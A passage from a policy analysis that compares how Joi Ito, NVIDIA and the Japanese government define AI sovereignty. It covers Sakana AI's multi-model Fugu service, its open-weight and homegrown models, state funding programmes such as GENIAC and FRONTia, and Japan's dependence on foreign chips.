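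Being able to switch suppliers still makes a country harder to coerce. To put real pressure on it, the United States would have to stop sales by three of its most valuable companies, and all three would lobby against that. This is a better argument for Ito's deterrence than the idea that customers could get around an order. It is weaker in a serious crisis, when a government may accept the lost sales and the companies' opposition.

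Even a successful switch to another model can reduce performance. On SWE-Bench Pro, losing Opus 4.8 and switching to GPT-5.5 would lower a customer's score from 69.2 to 58.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, losing the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would lower the score by less than a point. A useful test of Fugu as a safeguard would remove one supplier at a time, then every American one, and measure how far its scores fall. The Institute of Geoeconomics pointed out that orchestration reduces exposure to any one model but not dependence on the wider AI ecosystem, including chips.

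### Models that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models offer the best reply to this objection. If a Japanese ministry already has a capable model on its own machines, it will still have a working system, though a weaker one, after an order against all three American suppliers. Businesses have shown that switching to open weights can work, though they did it to cut costs. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, describes how model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers, from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent. The margin turned positive again after Harvey built a model on China's Kimi K3.

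Sakana's own version of this reply is Namazu, a family of open models that it adapts to Japanese. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Namazu has used open weights from Meta and DeepSeek. Namazu Small, built on an NVIDIA model, has 30 billion parameters, which is small enough for a company to consider running it on its own hardware. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) promises details of an on-premises version in the first half of December.

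But Sakana has no right to the next version of these models. Meta, NVIDIA or DeepSeek could keep it private, or their governments could block it. The strongest open models also need far more hardware than Namazu Small. Sakana said in June that it planned to add open models and its own models to Fugu's pool. That would give customers a fallback and make the promise about export controls easier to believe.

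### Why is Sakana now training its own model?

On 26 October 2026, Takuya Akiba, who started the model-merging project and is now Sakana's chief scientist, announced that the company would pre-train its own series of language models, provisionally called Sawara. The first model, a small one, is due in spring 2027, and Sakana plans to release a larger one later that year.

This is a clear change for the company, which had presented its methods as an alternative to "training yet another large foundation model from scratch" in its post on the Series B funding round. Ha gave CNBC an economic explanation, according to 凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026). He still thinks foundation models lose value faster than almost any other asset in history, and that Sakana was wise not to buy into them three years ago. But he says progress in AI has made training from scratch practical. Sakana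 plans to use AI agents to help design the pre-training experiments, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026).

Ha and Ito both observe that models quickly become obsolete. Ito sees this as a reason not to race, while Ha thinks it matters less once a model is cheap enough to replace. Whether Ha is right depends on costs that Sakana will discover only by doing the training, and training a small model will give it only a partial idea of what a large one would cost.

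Sawara doesn't necessarily contradict Ito, however. He argued against copying ChatGPT and against every country building a frontier model, which leaves room for a smaller model that runs inside a factory or ministry. Faisal reports that Ha has manufacturing and industry in mind in the long term, with on-premises use central to the plan. If Sawara joins Fugu's pool as one model among several, it adds a domestic option to the foreign ones. Sawara is also closer than Ito's op-ed to his 2024 view that the ability to develop AI matters most. But if the larger version becomes an attempt to match the American leaders, it will be the kind of race Ito warned against.

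Sawara adds little to the protection Namazu already offers against a cut-off next year, because a downloaded model keeps working. Sawara's first advantage is control over the training data and methods, which EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) gives as a reason for building from scratch. The second is that its next version wouldn't depend on a foreign company's decision to publish a new model. Japan would get this second advantage only if Sakana kept training new models and kept getting the chips to do it.

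## How does Ito's meaning compare with NVIDIA's and the Japanese government's?

In 2026, Ito defined AI sovereignty as having options rather than owning a model. This conflicts with the best-known definition, NVIDIA's, under which a country has sovereign AI when it produces AI itself. The Japanese government's latest plan reads much like Ito's op-ed, but the trade ministry is also paying for a large homegrown model.

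### NVIDIA's definition

In *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an early 2024 post on NVIDIA's blog, Lee defines the term as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks." She includes foundation models that local teams develop and train on local data to reflect a country's dialects, culture and practices. A country that only uses AI, however securely, doesn't meet this definition.

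In February 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai that every country needed to own the production of its intelligence, as Caulfield reported in *NVIDIA CEO*. When a minister from the United Arab Emirates asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country, Huang stressed infrastructure and said that it was "not that costly". He said he would begin by putting the country's language and culture into its own large language model.

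VentureBeat quotes Huang as saying that countries can't afford to export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them." This is the old argument against exporting raw materials and buying back finished goods, applied to data. It resembles Ito's 2025 worry about digital trade deficits. But Huang doesn't warn in any of these accounts that a government might cut a country off, which is the danger behind Ito's 2026 op-ed.

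Huang repeated the argument in Tokyo in November 2024. According to NVIDIA's *Every Industry, Every Company, Every Country Must Produce a New Industrial Revolution*, he said Japan could use its language, culture and data to make software agents and AI for robots. NVIDIA also announced a supercomputer for the telecoms group SoftBank, which it said would support sovereign AI projects such as language models designed for Japan.

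The supercomputer would use NVIDIA's chips, as do most of the national projects Lee describes. So NVIDIA's "own infrastructure" means data centres inside the country, regardless of who designed the hardware in them. A definition that also required domestically designed chips would exclude nearly all of NVIDIA's customers.

NVIDIA still emphasises infrastructure, data and workforce, and now explicitly includes local ownership of data centres. In July 2026 it listed five elements of a national AI strategy, according to *NVIDIA pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026). It said a country should treat AI as an economic and security priority, train its workforce, train models on local data, support a domestic industry and create locally owned "AI factories", NVIDIA's name for data centres that produce AI.

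On 16 July, Huang told an audience at a trade ministry event that "Japan cannot outsource its national intelligence", according to the transcript *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Delivers Major AI Keynote* (2026). He meant the skills in Japanese factories, shipyards and hospitals, which could disappear as experienced workers retire. In the same speech he offered to supply the computers, several open models and the software for training robots. In its announcement that day, NVIDIA (2026) called the project "national AI infrastructure" rather than sovereign AI.

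### From "state sovereignty" to "AI sovereignty"

Japanese officials have mostly avoided the phrase "sovereign AI". Asia Times notes that the government didn't use it in its AI Strategy 2022. The phrase doesn't appear in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) either, the first plan under Japan's new AI law. The plan's main slogan is "Trustworthy AI", though it also refers to "state sovereignty" and to Japan's capacity to research, develop and operate AI for itself. In the plan, the government also says it wants to correct Japan's "digital deficits".

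The government introduced a new term seven months later, when it set out its aim of open "AI Sovereignty" in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July. The Japanese draft uses *AI shuken*, with the ordinary Japanese word for sovereignty rather than the English loanword companies tend to prefer. The government says Japan must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and should manage several models together so that its systems keep running. It wants more autonomy in government, defence and critical infrastructure, where an interruption would do the most harm.

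The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already explained the change of term in May. In the English edition of its white paper, the party argues that a debate about sovereign AI is too narrow if it is only about having a domestic general-purpose model. "Domestic production is not an end in itself", it says, and Japan should be able to switch suppliers.

This is very close to Ito's position. He sits on the expert panel that the government consults when it revises the plan, so the agreement isn't independent support for his view. But he probably isn't the source of the new wording. The cabinet's "open" sovereignty resembles the party's phrase "open, networked AI sovereignty", and the party published its paper before the American restriction that prompted Ito's op-ed.

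About 180,000 government employees can use GENAI, the government's AI service for its staff. The cabinet describes it as an embodiment of AI sovereignty because it doesn't tie ministries to one supplier or foundation model. The cabinet also wants GENAI to make active use of models developed in Japan. Ito's definition doesn't require the use of Japanese models, although his earlier request for government contracts would favour it.

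The government also wants other countries to depend on Japan, a goal it calls "strategic indispensability". Japanese companies are important suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, and the cabinet hopes to add industrial data and robots. Ito relies more on being able to leave a supplier, which gives Japan little protection if Washington restricts all American models at once. Japan could still bargain with its chipmaking supplies, but withholding them would hurt Japanese exporters too and probably wouldn't restore access to a model quickly.

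Fear of a cut-off has since entered Japan's security policy. In August 2026, government experts discussing national security raised the risk that a foreign provider might suspend its service or extract data. They urged the government to secure continuous access and strengthen domestic development. This account comes from the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security*, an AI-generated summary, so it is more reliable on which topics came up than on anyone's exact position.

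Using several foreign services guards against a suspension but may worsen the other risk by sending Japanese data to more companies. Ito does not resolve this problem. The government at least acknowledges it in its second plan, where it promises to address the leakage of sensitive information overseas.

### What the state is paying for

The trade ministry's main programme for AI developers is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which began in February 2024. It helps companies and researchers pay for computing power, supports trials that use new data, and introduces developers to possible partners. Asia Times counted 30 projects in its first two rounds, including Japanese language models and self-driving systems for Japanese roads.

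GENIAC's developers and the state both still need foreign equipment. The trade ministry spent 36 billion yen on the public supercomputer ABCI 3.0, which Hewlett-Packard Enterprise, an American company, built with NVIDIA chips. Like NVIDIA, the ministry seems to care more about where a computer is located than about who designed it. In slides from April 2026, ministry officials say Japan should build reliable, efficient computing infrastructure at home, but they don't say the chips must be Japanese.

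In the same slides, officials describe a much larger project, which the ministry now calls FRONTia. It is meant to build a homegrown multimodal foundation model, one that handles text, images, sound and eventually physical measurements. Companies would adapt the model for robots, factories and vehicles. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* puts the first award at 387.3 billion yen. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* reports that state support could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, though the later money is conditional.

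The main developer, Noetra, is a private company founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The ministry's first target for Noetra is a model with about the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies already use, with broader abilities to come later. From 2026 to 2030, the project is supposed to release the weights of at least one model a year to Japanese developers.

Officials give two reasons for starting again from a homegrown base model. One is that Japanese companies need a model they can safely train on their factory data. This is a good reason not to send the data to a foreign service, but a company can also keep its data private by training a downloaded foreign model on its own machines. A homegrown model has a clearer advantage if companies are willing to pool data for its pre-training, which they would be unlikely to do for a foreign developer.

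The other reason is Japan's digital deficit, which was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. NEDO, the state agency that funds the project, warns in an outline that the deficit will grow if Japan's specialist models are built on foreign ones. Renting a foreign model through an API does add to the deficit, but an open-weight model usually costs nothing to download, so relying on one adds little.

The digital deficit also leaves out chips, because it measures trade in services and chips are goods. Noetra plans to use 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors. Tom's Hardware, using a Morgan Stanley estimate, values them at about 1.5 billion dollars before memory, networking and cooling. That is about a quarter of the maximum state support over five years. Japan could reduce its digital deficit with a homegrown model and still send a large part of the savings to NVIDIA.

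### What has to be domestic?

| | NVIDIA | Japanese government, 2026 | Ito, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data centres yes, chips no | More at home, especially for strategic uses; foreign chips accepted | No |
| Data | Yes | Sensitive data needs protection from leaking abroad | Control yes; location unclear |
| Model | Yes, at least in the 2024 definition | A mixture, including a homegrown base for robotics | No |
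| Skills | Yes | Yes, with recruits from abroad | Enough to test, combine and switch models |
| Final decisions | Not part of the definition | People must stay responsible | Yes |

Ito and the government differ in a way that the last row does not show. Ito wants Japan, rather than a foreign company or government, to interpret sensitive information and act on it. The Japanese draft of the second plan addresses people handing decisions to machines, and compares arrangements in which a person takes part in each task, supervises the whole process, or uses AI as a tool while leading the work. An official in Tokyo who approved every recommendation from an AI system would formally meet Ito's condition but might not meet the government's.

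Ito has also changed his view on skills. In 2024 he thought the ability to develop AI mattered most, which was closer to NVIDIA's emphasis on a local workforce. In 2026 he asks for the skills of an expert customer, which are easier to acquire but wouldn't be enough to build a replacement if foreign developers stopped supplying models.

### A foreign model adapted in Japan

Suppose a Japanese shipbuilder downloads a Chinese open-weight model. A Tokyo company post-trains it on the shipbuilder's welding records, and the shipbuilder runs it on NVIDIA chips in its own yard. Does the shipbuilder have sovereign AI?

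The shipbuilder's model meets only part of NVIDIA's 2024 definition. The computers and the welding data are in Japan, and local engineers did the final training, but a foreign team did the pre-training on data the shipbuilder can't inspect. NVIDIA has since become more flexible. In July 2026 it said that its work with Japan's AI leaders on an open AI ecosystem "strengthens national capability". NVIDIA publishes its own open models, so it has a reason to count a model with a foreign base as a national achievement.

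The Japanese government would probably accept the system for a shipyard, because the welding records stay in Japan and no foreign supplier can suspend the model. In its second plan, the cabinet supports open-weight models and wants better post-training as well as pre-training. But it also wants to work with "like-minded countries", so it might object to a Chinese base model in a warship or power station. NEDO's warning about foreign base models applies to the shipyard too.

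For Ito, the model is a useful option because nobody can withdraw it. But he would want the shipbuilder to be able to switch to other models, and Japanese experts to test this one before anyone relied on it. If managers in Japan also made the final decisions, he could call the arrangement sovereign even though the model came from China and the chips from the United States.

All three positions are weakest on chips. An export ban wouldn't stop the processors already in the yard, but the shipbuilder would struggle to replace or add to them. Ito's advice to use several suppliers should apply to chips as much as to models, but one supplier dominates the chip market. The government's plans to research AI chips and strengthen domestic production address the problem most directly, though not soon enough for a company that needs processors next year.

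Sakana's low-cost GENIAC project, built on open models, is an example of this approach. Namazu Small takes it further, because its base model comes from NVIDIA. A customer running it on NVIDIA's chips would depend on one American company for both the hardware and the next version of the base model.

### Who benefits from each definition?

NVIDIA's definition encourages governments to buy its products. If every country needs its own data centres, NVIDIA can sell to every country instead of only to a few American cloud companies. VentureBeat quotes a company executive calling this a "multi-billion dollar opportunity". *How Convenient*, The Next Platform's report on Huang's 2024 campaign, called sovereign AI a "big win for Nvidia".

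NVIDIA also has a financial interest in Sakana. According to the trade ministry's minutes, Ito told the ministry's committee that Sakana first wanted a Silicon Valley investor to set its price, so that the market wouldn't value it only for its Japanese. Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, led that investment. Sakana then sought one more "endorsement" from overseas before approaching Japanese companies. NVIDIA provided it by accepting Sakana's valuation and investing a considerable sum, and Japan's three largest banks followed.

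So approval from NVIDIA, an American chipmaker, helped Sakana win over Japanese investors, and Sakana now sells sovereign AI. This fits Ito's view that Japan should work with foreign companies, and it doesn't show that NVIDIA influenced his opinions. But it gives Sakana little reason to draw attention to Japan's dependence on NVIDIA's chips.

Sakana's idea of sovereignty has also changed with its products. When Sakana AI announced in November 2025 that it had raised about 32 billion yen, it described sovereign AI as AI "tailored to national cultures and values", which is closer to Huang's language than to Ito's. The company argued that competition was moving from pre-training to post-training, and that Japan should concentrate on post-training because it couldn't realistically match American and Chinese spending on compute. It planned to spend some of the money on post-training. It did not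 name NVIDIA among the investors in that round.

By June 2026 Sakana was selling orchestration, the approach Ito was recommending in the Korea Times. By October it had turned to pre-training. Sakana may simply be building what it thinks Japan needs and changing its mind as costs fall. Still, there is reason to be wary when a company's view of what a country needs keeps matching its latest product. Sakana's defence unit gives it another reason to stress the dangers of foreign dependence.

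The Japanese government wants a domestic industry as well as a secure supply of AI. The trade ministry hopes Japanese companies will win more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth about 20 trillion yen. Officials who want to fund an industry can benefit from calling it a security need, since voters may accept high spending on security more readily than a subsidy to SoftBank and Sony.

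None of this makes the arguments wrong. Ito's claim that Washington can interrupt access to American models is true regardless of who makes it, because Washington had just done so. A person's interests matter more when a claim depends on numbers they chose or tests they ran, or when they leave out a cheaper alternative.

For this reason, Huang's claim that national AI is "not that costly" needs outside evidence. Japan's first award to FRONTia suggests that the cost can be very high, although a multimodal model for robots is much more ambitious than the language model Huang recommended to a developing country. A government should also compare the cost of owning a data centre with that of renting one from a domestic company, since renting might give it similar protection for less money.

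Sakana's own results for Fugu need the same kind of check. But Ito's more general point, that several suppliers are safer than one, doesn't depend on Fugu. A ministry could follow his advice with a competitor's product or its own software.

The trade ministry's measure of success also needs checking. The ministry wants at least 80 percent of Japanese companies that put AI into robots and other machines to use the FRONTia model in development by the 2030 fiscal year. But it will count only companies that receive a certain amount of state support, so it could reach the target by requiring companies to use the model in return for that support. A better test would be how many unsubsidised companies choose the homegrown model when they could download a foreign one for free.
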